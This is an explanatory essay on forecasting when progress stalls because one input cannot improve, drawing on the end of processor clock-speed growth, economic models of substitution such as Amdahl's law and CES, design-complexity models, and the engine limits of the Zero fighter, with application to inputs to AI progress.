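# Forecasting when progress stalls because one essential input cannot be improved

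## What a limiting input is, and what it means for progress to stall

A limiting input, or bottleneck, is the input whose shortage or lack of improvement currently holds back the whole. While it does, improving the other inputs adds little. Computer processors ran into one in the mid-2000s. A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it takes per second. Intel's PC chips ran at 5 million steps per second in 1979 and 3.8 billion, or 3.8 gigahertz (GHz), in 2004. The journalist Gruener, in *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip*, put the increase at more than 750-fold in 25 years.

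Rapid growth in processor clock speeds then ended. In October 2004 Intel cancelled its 4 GHz Pentium 4, which it had already postponed once, and moved the resources to chips with two processors, or cores, on one piece of silicon (Semiconductor Digest, 2004). Over the next ten years, the base speed of Intel's desktop chips rose by only 5%. Intel did not announce one with a base speed of 4.0 GHz until June 2014, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade at the Ceiling* (2014).

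### Why clock speeds stopped rising

The physical cause is heat. A chip consists of transistors, tiny switches that engineers combine into gates. Each time a gate switches, it uses energy in proportion to its capacitance (roughly, how much charge it must move) times the square of the supply voltage. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues worked out what happens when engineers shrink all of a transistor's dimensions and its voltage by the same factor κ, typically 1.4 per generation. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) goes through the arithmetic. The same area holds κ² times as many gates, about twice as many, and each gate switches κ times faster. The energy per switch falls by a factor of κ³, with one κ from the capacitance and two from the squared voltage. Power per unit of area is the product of the three, κ² × κ × 1/κ³ = 1, so it does not change.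 Under this pattern, called Dennard scaling, a chip could double in complexity and run 40% faster without getting any hotter.

The scheme works only if the voltage keeps falling, but by about 2004 it no longer could. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is switched off. The amount depends on its threshold voltage, which is the height of the energy barrier that holds the electrons back. Lowering the threshold by 100 millivolts multiplies the leakage by about ten. Designers started with thresholds of around 800 millivolts, where leakage was too small to matter, so for years they could lower the threshold and the supply voltage together. By the 90-nanometre generation, which Intel used for its 3.8 GHz chip, leakage had grown enough to affect the whole chip's power use, and both voltages almost stopped falling.

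If the voltage stays constant, the energy per switch falls only by a factor of κ. A full chip of new gates running at their new speed would then draw κ² × κ × 1/κ = κ² times the power of the old one, or about twice as much. Within the old power budget, a designer could run half the chip 1.4 times faster, whereas classic scaling had offered nearly three times the performance. Chips had also already reached the limit of air cooling, which cannot handle much more than 130 watts. Intel's president at the time, Paul Otellini, explained the change of course in CRN's *Intel Clears Up Post-Tejas Confusion*: "You just can't ship desktop processors at 150 W."

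The earlier trend had also depended on resources that could run out. Clock speeds had risen faster than transistor speeds because designers kept cutting the work done in each step. A step lasted 60 to 90 basic gate delays at the end of the 1980s, but only 12 to 25 by 2003–2004. These shorter steps used much more power. With the improvement in transistors factored out, the National Research Council estimates that the Pentium 4 ran at about 6 times the speed of Intel's i486 of the late 1980s and used 23 times the power. A straight line would have fitted the clock speeds of those years very well, but it would not have shown that part of the growth came from using up a fixed power budget.

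### What stopped and what only slowed

A plateau is a period in which a stated measure of performance stops rising. The words "a stated measure" matter, because clock speed is a poor guide to how much work a processor gets done. The programmer Preshing (2012), in *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance*, compared benchmark scores for single-threaded work, in which the processor goes through one sequence of instructions. These are some of the machines:

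| Available | Processor | Clock speed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2004 | Intel Pentium 4 | 3.2 GHz | 8.1 |
| July 2006 | Intel Core 2 Duo E6300 | 1.9 GHz | 11.4 |
| September 2008 | Intel Core 2 Duo T9600 | 2.8 GHz | 17.9 |
| July 2010 | Intel Core i3-540 | 3.1 GHz | 24.3 |
| June 2011 | Intel Pentium G850 | 2.9 GHz | 31.7 |

Between the first machine and the last, the clock speed fell by 9% but the score almost quadrupled, because the chips did more in each clock cycle. Even so, scores grew by only about 20% a year after 2004, compared with about 52% a year between 1996 and 2004, when they rose 28-fold. The earlier figure agrees with the National Research Council, which found growth above 50% a year until about 2004. So clock speed reached a plateau, while single-threaded performance went through a slowdown, meaning that it kept rising but at a lower rate.

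The two are easy to confuse. The committee's best-known chart shows processor performance growing about 100-fold per decade before 2004 and only about 2-fold per decade afterwards. But the chart uses clock rate to stand for performance, as the National Research Council acknowledges in a note to it. At the rate in Preshing's table, performance would grow about sixfold in ten years. The slowdown was large, but the chart made it look about three times worse than it was.

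Total throughput, the work that all the cores on a chip do together, held up better. Intel's 2014 chip had four cores, about 1.4 billion transistors and a power rating of 88 watts, while the 3.8 GHz Pentium 4 had about 125 million transistors and a rating of 115 watts. Chipmakers added cores because a simpler, slower core uses less energy per instruction, so several of them can do more work than one fast core within the same power limit. Berkeley Lab's *The MANYCORE Revolution* described how the industry had stopped raising clock rates and was doubling the number of cores every 18 months instead.

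Multiple cores are an example of a workaround, which is a substitute, a saving or a redesign that removes or loosens the limit set by an input. They loosened the limit only for some users. Work that splits into independent parts gained a great deal, but a program in which each instruction waits for the result of the last gained nothing from the extra cores. Berkeley Lab estimated that a single core in 2006 was nearly three times slower than the old trend would have made it. Training an AI model splits well, and most of it runs on graphics processors. The magazine Asterisk gives a doubling time of roughly two years for the peak speed of these chips and attributes it mainly to smaller transistors and more cores. A plateau in one measure can therefore go with steady growth in usefulness, depending on the use.

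### Inputs that are fixed, slow or expensive

People who say that an input "has run out" can mean different things. Some inputs are fixed. In a transistor, for example, temperature and the charge of the electron determine how fast leakage rises as the barrier falls. More spending can't change that rate unless the transistor is replaced with a device that works on another principle.

Other inputs grow, but too slowly. Engineers are getting better at supplying power to chips and removing heat, but not nearly as fast as designers would like to add switching. The forecast in such cases depends on how fast the input grows compared with demand for it, and changes if either rate changes.

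An input may also be limiting only because it is expensive. Manufacturers have tried chilling chips, which reduces leakage. The cooling usually costs more than it is worth for an office computer, but the National Research Council thought it might be worthwhile in a large enough computing centre. A limit of this kind disappears when the output becomes valuable enough to justify the expense. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, and a stall is much more likely when this elasticity is low.

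### Lag and gap

When a leader stalls, the lag and the gap between it and a rival can change. The lag is the time between the leader reaching a level of performance and the rival reaching it, in months or years. The gap is the difference in their performance on the same date, in the units used to measure performance.

Suppose that in June 2011, when the best chip in the table scored 31.7, a rival's best chip scored 17.9, the leader's level of September 2008. The lag is 33 months and the gap is 13.8 points. If the leader stops at 31.7 and the rival keeps retracing the leader's path at the leader's old pace, the rival closes the gap after another 33 months without getting any faster. The lag has not shrunk, because the rival reached each score 33 months after the leader did.

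### The inputs to AI progress

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. To train one, developers feed it text in short pieces. The model assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The training program compares these probabilities with the piece that actually follows and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The average error is called the loss. After repeating this many times on a large share of the text on the internet, developers train the model further on examples of good answers and on tasks where a program or a person rewards success.

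In *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down*, Henshall (2023) attributes progress in AI to compute, data and algorithms. All three have researchers working on them and money funding that work.

Compute is the amount of calculation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Researchers use training compute to make a model and experiment compute to test research ideas. The first artificial neural network, from 1957, took about 700,000 operations to train, and OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, took an estimated 21 septillion (21 followed by 24 zeros).

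The model learns from data, at first mostly text written by people. More data gives it more examples of how one piece of language follows another. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to the size of the model, its data and its compute. In the scaling law OpenAI published in 2020, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, according to Asterisk.

Algorithms are the methods of training and running a model. Algorithmic progress here means finding algorithms that give the same performance with less compute or data. The research institute Epoch AI estimated, in work that Henshall cites, that this progress was equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months. Effective compute is the actual compute multiplied by this gain.

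Researchers find the better algorithms. They need experiment compute to learn which ideas work, so adding people without adding machines may achieve little.

Developers need money for chips, electricity and salaries. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train. Since about 2010, training compute has grown largely because developers spent more on each model, though computation also became cheaper. Spending can grow faster than the economy only for a limited time. Chip designers had a similarly limited ability to increase power use, which they exhausted before 2004.

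### Two measures of AI performance

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, which is 50% unless another rate is given. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates these times for a set of tasks, mostly in software. It gives the same tasks to the AI system and fits a curve of the system's success rate against human working time. A system with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though the system itself may need only minutes.

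The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), produced by Epoch AI, combines an AI model's results on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, into a single score. A statistical model estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each AI model together, so old and new models can be compared on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

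Both measures could mislead as clock speed did. If the tests become too easy, scores can flatten while the systems keep improving. Scores can also rise without the systems becoming much more useful to people.

### Three questions for a forecaster

Anyone who predicts a stall has to judge whether the input will limit progress, whether a workaround will arrive in time, and whether rivals face the same limit.

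Knowing that a limit exists is much easier than knowing when it will bind, and even the people who knew most about processors misjudged the timing. In February 2001 Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's architecture chief, warned that on their current design path chips would be as hot as nuclear reactors by the end of the decade, according to The Register's *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips* (2001). He correctly identified heat as the limit and named multiple cores as a remedy. Yet thirteen months later, in a speech covered by Route Fifty's *Intel exec* (2002), he predicted 30 GHz desktop computers by 2010 and pointed to new transistor designs from the laboratory. In 2005, after Intel had cancelled its 4 GHz chip, the semiconductor industry's roadmap still projected a steep rise in clock rates.

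Some researchers had argued for the workaround, putting several processors on one chip, since the mid-1990s, but few people took much notice while single processors were improving by more than 50% a year. Because the idea already existed, Intel could plan to ship dual-core chips within about a year when the power limit arrived. But in 2011 the National Research Council still saw no convincing general way to program parallel machines, and warned that it would be "game over" for growth in computing performance if parallel software did not spread. A workaround can therefore be ready in hardware years before everything else that has to change with it.

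Leakage and heat limited every maker of such chips, so no competitor could carry on to 10 GHz, but they could still compete on other things. AMD's Athlon 64 FX-57 of June 2005 scored 10.5 in Preshing's comparison at 2.8 GHz, above the 8.1 that Intel's Pentium 4 had reached at 3.2 GHz sixteen months earlier. When a limit stops the leader, rivals can close the gap until they reach the same limit, or overtake the leader if the limit doesn't apply to them.

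## How one fixed input caps the output of the whole

A fixed input can stop the growth of the whole or only slow it, depending on how the inputs combine. Economists and engineers have several models of this. In the simplest, output cannot grow past the limit set by the fixed input, however much the other inputs improve. More realistic models allow some further growth, and how much depends on quantities that a forecaster can try to estimate.

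### Fixed proportions

A bicycle needs one frame and two wheels. A workshop with 100 frames and 60 wheels can build 30 bicycles, and a thousand more frames wouldn't change that. If each unit of output takes a units of input X and b units of input Z, then output Y is the smaller of two numbers:

Y = min(X/a, Z/b)

When two inputs must be combined in fixed proportions, output stops growing as soon as the scarcer input does. Growth resumes once someone finds more of that input, and continues until the other input becomes the scarce one.

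In supply crises, people often assume that a shortage of one input will cap the output of the whole economy. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) examines one such case, Germany's loss of Russian gas. Russia supplied 55% of Germany's gas in 2021, and after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Germans argued about what would happen without it. The chancellor forecast that industries would have to shut down, while a group of economists calculated that the economy would adapt. Deliveries then fell very substantially, and the economy did at least as well as the economists had expected, according to Marginal Revolution's *Substitutes Are Everywhere* (2023). Germany reduced its gas consumption by about 20%, with cuts of 26% in industry and 17% in households. If output had stood in fixed proportion to gas, it would have fallen by a fifth. Instead, Moll and colleagues found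 that the economy shrank mildly for one quarter in the winter of 2022–2023 and then stagnated.

The case is weaker evidence than it looks, because Germany replaced much of the Russian gas with gas from elsewhere. The economy had to cope with 20% less gas rather than 55% less. Even so, production in energy-intensive industries dropped a lot, and in 2022 German workers' real wages fell by the most since records began in 1950. A single plant may well need its inputs in nearly fixed proportions. A glassworks can't run its furnace on much less gas, but its customers can import glass, so the economy as a whole is more flexible than the firms in it.

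### Amdahl's law

In many processes the steps run one after another, so the total time is the sum of the times for each step. A slow step then limits the total even if every other step becomes instantaneous. Amdahl (1967), then an engineer at IBM, used this to argue against building computers out of many processors that work in parallel. He found that about 40% of the instructions in ordinary computing jobs were "housekeeping", or managing data, and that this share had hardly changed in ten years. He thought a machine dedicated to one purpose might halve the share, but that cutting it to a third of its size was highly improbable. Housekeeping appeared to be sequential, so extra processors could not share it. He concluded that parallel machines could run at most five to seven times faster than sequential ones.

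Amdahl's paper contains no equations. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, gives the formula that now goes by his name:

Speed-up = 1 / (s + p/N)

The speed-up is 1/(s + p/N), where s is the share of the original time spent on work nobody can speed up, p is the rest (so s + p = 1), and N is the factor by which the rest gets faster. As N grows, p/N approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1/s. Amdahl's range fits this formula. If s is half of 40%, or 20%, the ceiling is 5, and if s is a third of 40%, or about 13%, the ceiling is 7.5.

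A job takes 100 minutes, 10 of which nobody can shorten. If the other 90 minutes of work go 10 times faster, the job takes 10 + 9 = 19 minutes, which is 5.3 times faster. If they go 100 times faster, it takes 10.9 minutes, which is 9.2 times faster. The whole job can never become 10 times faster, because the fixed part takes 10 minutes and the rest always takes some time.

Meanwhile the fixed part has grown from 10% of the total time to 53% and then to 92%. At the start, doubling the speed of that part would have saved 5 minutes out of 100. At the end, it would save 5 minutes out of 10.9 and almost double the speed of the whole. So the incentive to find a workaround grows as everything else improves, which is one reason to doubt that a limiting input will stay fixed for as long as a formula with a constant s implies.

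Amdahl was optimistic about bottlenecks. Critics had claimed for over a decade that single processors had reached their limits. He replied that engineers had overcome each earlier obstacle, although nobody could easily foresee how they would overcome the next: "If it were easy they would not have been left as bottlenecks." He also expected more from one large machine than from two small ones. Two processors with a shared memory would need about 2.2 times the hardware and deliver about 1.8 times the performance, whereas computers had historically delivered four times the performance for twice the cost. Single processors kept improving rapidly for almost four more decades, until heat became the limit.

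Amdahl's predicted limit on the speed of parallel machines has proved less accurate. At Sandia National Laboratories, Gustafson and his co-workers ran three scientific programs on a machine with 1,024 processors. The serial share was 0.4 to 0.8%, for which Amdahl's formula gives speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200, but they reported 1,016 to 1,021.

The explanation is that people with a bigger machine run a bigger job, with a finer grid or more time steps, instead of running the same job faster. The parallel work grows with the number of processors, while loading the program and other serial steps take about as long as before. Suppose serial work takes up 0.4% of a run on the 1,024-processor machine. A single processor would need 0.004 + 0.996 × 1,024, or about 1,020 times as long, for the same job. Amdahl's formula still holds for this job, but s, the serial share of the single-processor time,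 is only about four millionths.

Amdahl's law sets a ceiling on how much a particular task can be sped up, so a forecaster who applies it needs to know whether people will keep doing the same task or use the faster inputs for something larger. The ceiling matters if they want the answer to one fixed question as soon as possible, but it may hardly matter if they want to get as much as possible done in a day.

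### How easily one input replaces another

Both models above take the degree of substitution as given. Economists usually treat it as a number to estimate, with a formula that Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow introduced in 1961, as Biddle (2020), in *The Origins of the CES Production Function*, recounts. CES stands for constant elasticity of substitution. With two inputs X and Z the formula is

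Y = [a·X^ρ + (1 − a)·Z^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight a lies between 0 and 1, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which John Hicks and Joan Robinson each proposed in the early 1930s, according to HET Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution*. It relates the ratio in which a producer uses two inputs to the rate at which one can replace the other at the margin. In a competitive market that rate equals the relative price, so with σ = 0.5, if one input becomes 10% more expensive relative to the other, firms use about 5% less of it relative to the other.

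Suppose the two weights are equal, Z stays fixed at 1, and X rises from 1 to 10 and then to 100. Output starts at 1 and reaches these levels:

| Elasticity σ | Output at X = 10 | Output at X = 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | none |

Amdahl's law is the case σ = 0.5. Then ρ = −1, and the formula becomes 1/(0.5 + 0.5/X), the speed-up of a job when half of the work cannot go any faster.

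Whether output has a ceiling depends on the sign of ρ. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so X^ρ shrinks towards zero as X grows, leaving only the term with the fixed input, which caps output. A language model's loss behaves similarly when developers enlarge the model but not its training data. If σ is above 1, ρ is positive, so X^ρ and output both grow without limit. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes a product, here √X × √Z. Output still has no ceiling, but each tenfold increase in X multiplies it by only about 3.2.

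An elasticity below 1 doesn't by itself make a plateau likely. With equal weights, the ceiling is 2^(σ/(1−σ)), which is 2 at σ = 0.5, 16 at 0.8 and 512 at 0.9. At σ = 0.9, a hundredfold increase in X brings output to about 7.5, so the ceiling is too far away to affect any ordinary forecast, and one would see a slowdown rather than a plateau.

Estimates from real economies are too imprecise to settle this. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites a 2025 estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Other work on the United States puts it at 0.8 to 0.9 from 1948 to the 1980s, and lower since. In the simple example above, an elasticity of 0.4 to 0.5 caps output at 1.6 to 2 times today's level, while one of 0.8 to 0.9 caps it at 16 to 512 times.

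Spending shares can also help identify a bottleneck. If each input is paid what its last unit adds to output, then at σ = 0.5 the fixed input's share of total income rises from 50% at the start to 91% when X reaches 10 and 99% when X reaches 100. At σ = 2, its share falls to 24% and then 9%. So if the other inputs become plentiful and the scarce input takes a growing share of the budget, the scarce input is probably becoming a bottleneck. This is only a clue, since a monopolist can also raise an input's price.

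Jones and Tonetti extend the formula to a whole economy of many tasks, with an elasticity between tasks below 1. They call the scarce tasks "weak links". In the version without weights, total output equals the output of the one scarce task even if the output of every other task is infinite. As an example, Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive.

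Yet the American economy kept growing, and Jones and Tonetti attribute most of that growth to moving tasks from people to machines. They estimate that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, 87% of the growth in US business productivity up to 2023 would not have happened, even with machines improving at their actual rate. Better machines on the same tasks soon add little, because the weak links still limit output. In their simulations of the future, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes in the model explode around 2060, but only once the last weak links are gone. These numbers are uncertain because the paper is a preliminary draft and Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to establish which tasks firms automated and when, a step they call heroic.

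### Small changes and large ones

Hicks and Robinson's measure applies to small changes in inputs. To forecast a plateau, we need to predict what happens when one input grows by a factor of ten or a hundred, and experience with small changes is a poor guide to that.

Very different elasticities are hard to tell apart at first. In the example with equal weights, raising X by 10% raises output by 4.8% if σ is 0.5 and by 4.9% if σ is 2. Doubling X multiplies output by 1.33 in the first case and 1.46 in the second, while a hundredfold increase multiplies it by 1.98 and 30. A forecaster with a few years of data on modest growth in one input might therefore fit both curves about equally well and be unable to tell which one the technology follows.

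The elasticity of substitution can also change, and it tends to rise when people have time to reorganise. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the elasticity between capital and labour differs from the elasticity between tasks once firms can choose to automate more tasks. The German gas case also supports this. Marginal Revolution quotes the retrospective's conclusion that elasticities are larger for the whole economy than for single firms.

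But people also make the easiest substitutions first. Germany managed with a fifth less gas, which doesn't show that it could have managed with four fifths less. The formula can't represent either effect because it treats σ as a single constant. This is a reason to be cautious about any single estimate of σ, including those for researchers and compute in AI research.

### Technologies made of interacting parts

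The CES formula takes the inputs as given, so it does not explain why one of them improves more slowly than the rest. In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2011, first circulated in 2009), McNerney, Farmer and colleagues derive this difference from how the parts of a technology depend on each other.

In their model a technology consists of components, each with a cost, and the total cost is the sum. Changing one component affects others. A new engine, for example, may need a different gearbox. In the simplest version every component affects the same number of components, d, counting itself. Designers then improve the technology by trial and error, and each attempt goes as follows:

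1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find the cluster of d components that a change in it affects.
3. Draw a new random cost for every component in the cluster.
4. If the new costs add up to less than the old ones, adopt them all. Otherwise keep the old design.

The rule applies to the cluster as a whole. A cheaper engine doesn't help if the new gearbox adds as much cost as the engine saves. A component may become more expensive if the rest of the cluster makes up for it.

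In the simplest case, a component affects only itself, and each attempt to improve it draws a new cost at random, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. If the current cost is 0.1, a draw has a one in ten chance of being lower, and at 0.01 the chance falls to one in a hundred. A successful draw halves the cost on average, whatever the current level. Each halving therefore takes about twice as many attempts as the one before, so cost falls in inverse proportion to the number of attempts.

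With a cluster of d components, all the new costs have to be low at the same time. The chance of that is proportional to the cluster's current cost to the power d. Each halving of the cost then makes the next success 4 times rarer if d is 2, and 16 times rarer if d is 4. McNerney and colleagues also allow for components that are harder or easier to improve by themselves, with a parameter γ: the chance of drawing a cost below some low value c is proportional to c^γ. Even draws are the case γ = 1. After many attempts t, cost follows a power law:

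cost ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

A design with more components starts with a longer slow phase, but the exponent, which sets its eventual rate of improvement, depends only on how strongly the components interact.

In real designs, some components affect many others and some affect few. A component can get cheaper through any cluster that includes it, whether the attempt began with that component or another one, and it improves fastest through the smallest such cluster. The slowest component to improve is the one whose smallest cluster is larger than any other component's. The size of that cluster is the design complexity, d*, and the exponent for the whole technology becomes 1/(γd*).

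The slowest component sets the rate because the costs of the others shrink to a small share of the total. Suppose two components start with equal costs, γ = 1, and their quickest routes have sizes 2 and 4. After 10,000 times more attempts, the faster component's cost has fallen 100-fold and the slower one's 10-fold, so the slower one now accounts for 91% of the total. The same effort would have made a technology with d* = 2 100 times cheaper, and one with d* = 4 only 10 times cheaper.

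### Long pauses without a ceiling

When one component improves much more slowly than the rest, progress in the whole design is also less steady. McNerney and colleagues simulated a seven-component design in which the slowest component's quickest route to improvement had size 4 and the next slowest's had size 2. The total cost stayed flat for long stretches, then dropped suddenly at irregular intervals. In another design, four components tied for slowest, so their fluctuations averaged out and the total cost fell much more smoothly.

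The drops are large because of the rule for accepting changes. With γ = 1, after a successful draw for a cluster of four, each member costs on average a fifth of what the whole cluster cost before. The slow component had made up nearly all of that cost, so its own cost falls by around 80%. The other three may become more expensive, but they have quicker routes to improvement and soon become cheap again. The slow component then dominates the cost once more, and there is another wait before its next drop.

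With a cluster of four, each halving of cost makes the average wait for the next success 16 times as long. A pause far longer than any earlier one is therefore normal in such a technology, and someone who took it for a lasting plateau might be wrong the next year.

The model can't show that there are no ceilings, because it assumes that new costs can come arbitrarily close to zero. Some components have a physical floor, such as the leakage in a transistor at a given voltage, and a pause they cause may be permanent. The cost curve up to the pause looks the same whether the pause is temporary or permanent, so a forecaster has to find out which component dominates the cost and whether anything in principle stops it from improving.

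The random search is also unrealistic, as McNerney and colleagues acknowledge. Engineers learn from earlier attempts and know some science. They can redesign a product so that its parts affect each other less, which lowers d* and speeds up all later improvement. Koen Frenken, an economist at Eindhoven University of Technology, said in MIT News when the paper came out that firms and governments should spend research money on simplifying existing technologies as well as inventing new ones.

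### Tests of the model

In many industries, cost follows a power law, falling by about 20% each time cumulative production doubles. The model also predicts a power law, and it gives the 20% figure if γd* is 3. But nobody has an independent measure of γ, so almost any observed rate would fit some value of it. The prediction that technologies with higher d* improve more slowly is a stricter test. Engineers can read d* off a design structure matrix, a grid that records which components affect which, but the result depends on how finely they divide the product into components. Researchers also need a measurable proxy for the number of attempts, such as cumulative production or research spending.

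In 2011 Jessika Trancik, one of the model's developers, told MIT News that the group was only beginning to compare the model with data. She thought it would be most useful for comparing two technologies with similar components but different complexity, such as two kinds of solar cell.

Six years later Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, presented what they described as the first empirical evidence. They had annual rates of improvement for 27 technologies, from 3% to 65%, but apparently only one of these had a published design matrix, so they used patents instead. They read 60 patents closely and chose six words or word stems that often signal trouble between components, including "prevent", "undesirable" and "overcome". They then counted these in roughly the 100 most-cited patents for each technology. Relative to patent length, aircraft and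 electric power transmission had the highest counts, and CT scanners and superconductors the lowest. Technologies with fewer such words tended to improve faster. The correlation between the rate of improvement and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, and it stayed between 0.41 and 0.81 in 20 random subsets of 14 technologies.

A correlation of 0.56 accounts for about 31% of the variation. Basnet and Magee call the noise significant and suggest that it comes partly from the crude word counts and partly from another factor in their theory, how performance changes with the size of a device. The word counts might also reflect something else that slow-moving industries have in common. The study tests only the general claim that interactions slow improvement, using the average number of interactions. It doesn't test whether the slowest component sets the rate, or whether uneven designs improve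 in rare large steps. Those two claims are more useful for forecasting plateaus, but the evidence for them is still mostly the mathematics and the simulations.

### Reverse salients

Historians reached a similar idea from case studies. *Networks of Power* (1983), Thomas Hughes's history of electrification, describes how the parts of a large technical system advance together, though sometimes one falls behind and holds back the others. Hughes called the lagging part, which can be a machine or an organisation, a reverse salient, after a backward bulge in an army's front line.

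He distinguished a reverse salient from an ordinary bottleneck by what people want from the system. A weak part may limit output for years without bothering anyone if output is sufficient. It becomes a reverse salient when the people who run the system want more than that part allows, and it then draws engineers and money.

Thomas Edison's electricity supply is the main example. His engineers first had to improve the generators for his direct-current system, but distance was the harder problem. The system carried power at low voltage, which takes a large current, and the energy lost in a wire is proportional to the square of the current. Thicker copper wires reduce the loss but cost more. Supplying a customer twice as far away with the same loss takes four times the copper, because the wires must be twice as long and have twice the cross-section.

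Edison replaced his two-wire circuits with a three-wire system. Two circuits shared the middle wire, and the outer wires carried the power at twice the voltage of the lamps. This halved the current, so each wire needed only a quarter of the cross-section, and the three wires together contained three eighths of the copper in the two old ones. But the copper needed rises with the square of distance, so the same amount would reach only about 1.6 times as far. Edison also tried storage batteries and other arrangements of generators, but none of these changes fully solved the problem.

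The limit on how far Edison's direct-current system could send power disappeared only with the change to alternating current. A transformer can raise the voltage of alternating current for transmission and lower it again near the customer. At ten times the voltage, the same power needs a tenth of the current, and the same wire loses a hundredth as much energy. Edison's engineers could not add transformers to their existing system because transformers don't work with direct current.

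## Technological leads lost through one input

Edison's direct current could not carry power far, and it lost its lead to a competing system that could. People often attribute the decline of three other leaders to a single input as well. Japan's navy had the best carrier fighter in the Pacific but no engine powerful enough for its successor. Intel made the industry's densest chips until it fell years behind schedule trying to print finer lines with old equipment. British steelmakers had suitable ore, but they lost that advantage when a new process let German firms use ore that had been unsuitable. The single-input explanation is partly right in each case, but it is weakest for Intel.

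### The Zero and its engine

The Mitsubishi A6M, or Zero, entered service with the Japanese navy in July 1940. HistoryNet dates the Zero's superiority in the Pacific War from the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 to the fighting over Guadalcanal in the summer and autumn of 1942. The Zero could not compete with the second generation of American fighters that arrived in early 1943. In January 1944, one American pilot shot down 20 Zeros in 17 days.

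Jiro Horikoshi, the designer of Japan's Zero fighter, had to plan around a weak engine from the start. In the late 1930s Japan's aircraft engines produced 800 to 1,000 horsepower and could not be made much more powerful. American, British and German firms were already making engines of 1,200 horsepower and expected to reach 2,000.

Horikoshi's workaround was to save weight. He had holes cut in the internal parts wherever possible, used a new alloy that made the main wing spar 30% lighter, and persuaded the navy to relax its strength standards for parts he thought less important. He also left out armour and self-sealing fuel tanks, which close up around bullet holes. According to Invention & Technology, one Zero with a 940-horsepower engine weighed 5,500 pounds including fuel, ammunition and pilot, while American fighters weighed 7,500 pounds or more.

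At first this worked very well. The US Navy's Wildcat had about 300 horsepower more than the Zero, but each square foot of its wing carried 28.6 pounds, compared with the Zero's 24.3, according to Google Arts & Culture's *Mitsubishi A6M Zero Fighter*. A lightly loaded wing lets an aircraft turn more tightly, and no Allied fighter could follow a Zero through a turn.

But Horikoshi could save this weight only once. Adding guns or armour later required more power, but engine upgrades added only about 150 horsepower over the whole war. The fastest Zeros had around 1,130 horsepower and reached about 346 miles per hour, according to World History Encyclopedia's *Mitsubishi A6M Zero*, while the newer American fighters had more than twice the Zero's power.

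The Zero always had more power per pound than its American opponents, so comparing power-to-weight ratios does not show the problem. Some equipment, such as pilot armour, weighs about the same in any fighter. Adding 500 pounds of it would have made a Zero 9% heavier, but an American Hellcat, which weighed well over twice as much, less than 5% heavier.

### The successor that came too late

The navy asked Mitsubishi to start on a new carrier fighter towards the end of 1940, only months after the Zero had entered service. It had to ask again in April 1942, once Horikoshi's team had finished an improved Zero and a separate interceptor. According to *Mitsubishi A7M Reppu*, an online history of the aircraft, the navy's July 1942 specification required the fighter to exceed 397 miles per hour at altitude, carry heavier guns and still manoeuvre like a Zero. The fighter needed at least 2,000 horsepower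 to do this, and the only two Japanese engines expected to produce that much were still in development.

Mitsubishi's engineers concluded that the aircraft would be fast enough only with their own firm's MK9, the larger of the two engines. The rival NK9 was less powerful but further along in development, and the navy had already approved it for a bomber. So the navy told Mitsubishi to use it, according to *Warplanes of Japan*. The first prototype flew in May 1944. The design met its performance targets only in 1945, towards the end of its development, and Mitsubishi built nine, none of which saw combat.

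The delay had other causes besides the engine. Japan spread a small engineering workforce over more than 90 major types of combat aircraft, and by the time the navy gave the new fighters priority, raw materials were short and bombing had driven skilled workers out of the factories. HistoryNet also blames the Japanese expectation of a short war. If the navy expected to negotiate within a year or two, it had little reason to worry that an engine would be too weak by the third year.

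A better engine may also have been available. According to an unsourced post in the forum thread *Do we have any encounters of P51s with A6Ms?*, Horikoshi had wanted Mitsubishi's Kinsei engine from the beginning, but the navy thought it too powerful and approved it only in late 1944. If so, the limit was partly the navy's own choice. But the post gives the Kinsei version's speed as almost 360 miles per hour, only about 14 more than the fastest earlier Zeros, so using that engine sooner would not have closed the gap.

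### What the engine explains about the Zero

The dates don't fit well with the claim that the Zero lost its lead because of its engine. American pilots were already holding their own against it in 1942, before the new fighters arrived, in Wildcats with engines of roughly 1,200 horsepower. They had changed tactics, avoiding turning fights and instead attacking from above, firing in a single pass, and continuing to dive before climbing back up for another attack. The Zero dived poorly, and its controls were very stiff at high speed.

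Horikoshi gave the Zero a light structure largely because its engine was weak, so the engine also accounts for some of the damage that American guns did to the aircraft. The navy's demands for extreme range and manoeuvrability were another reason for the light structure.

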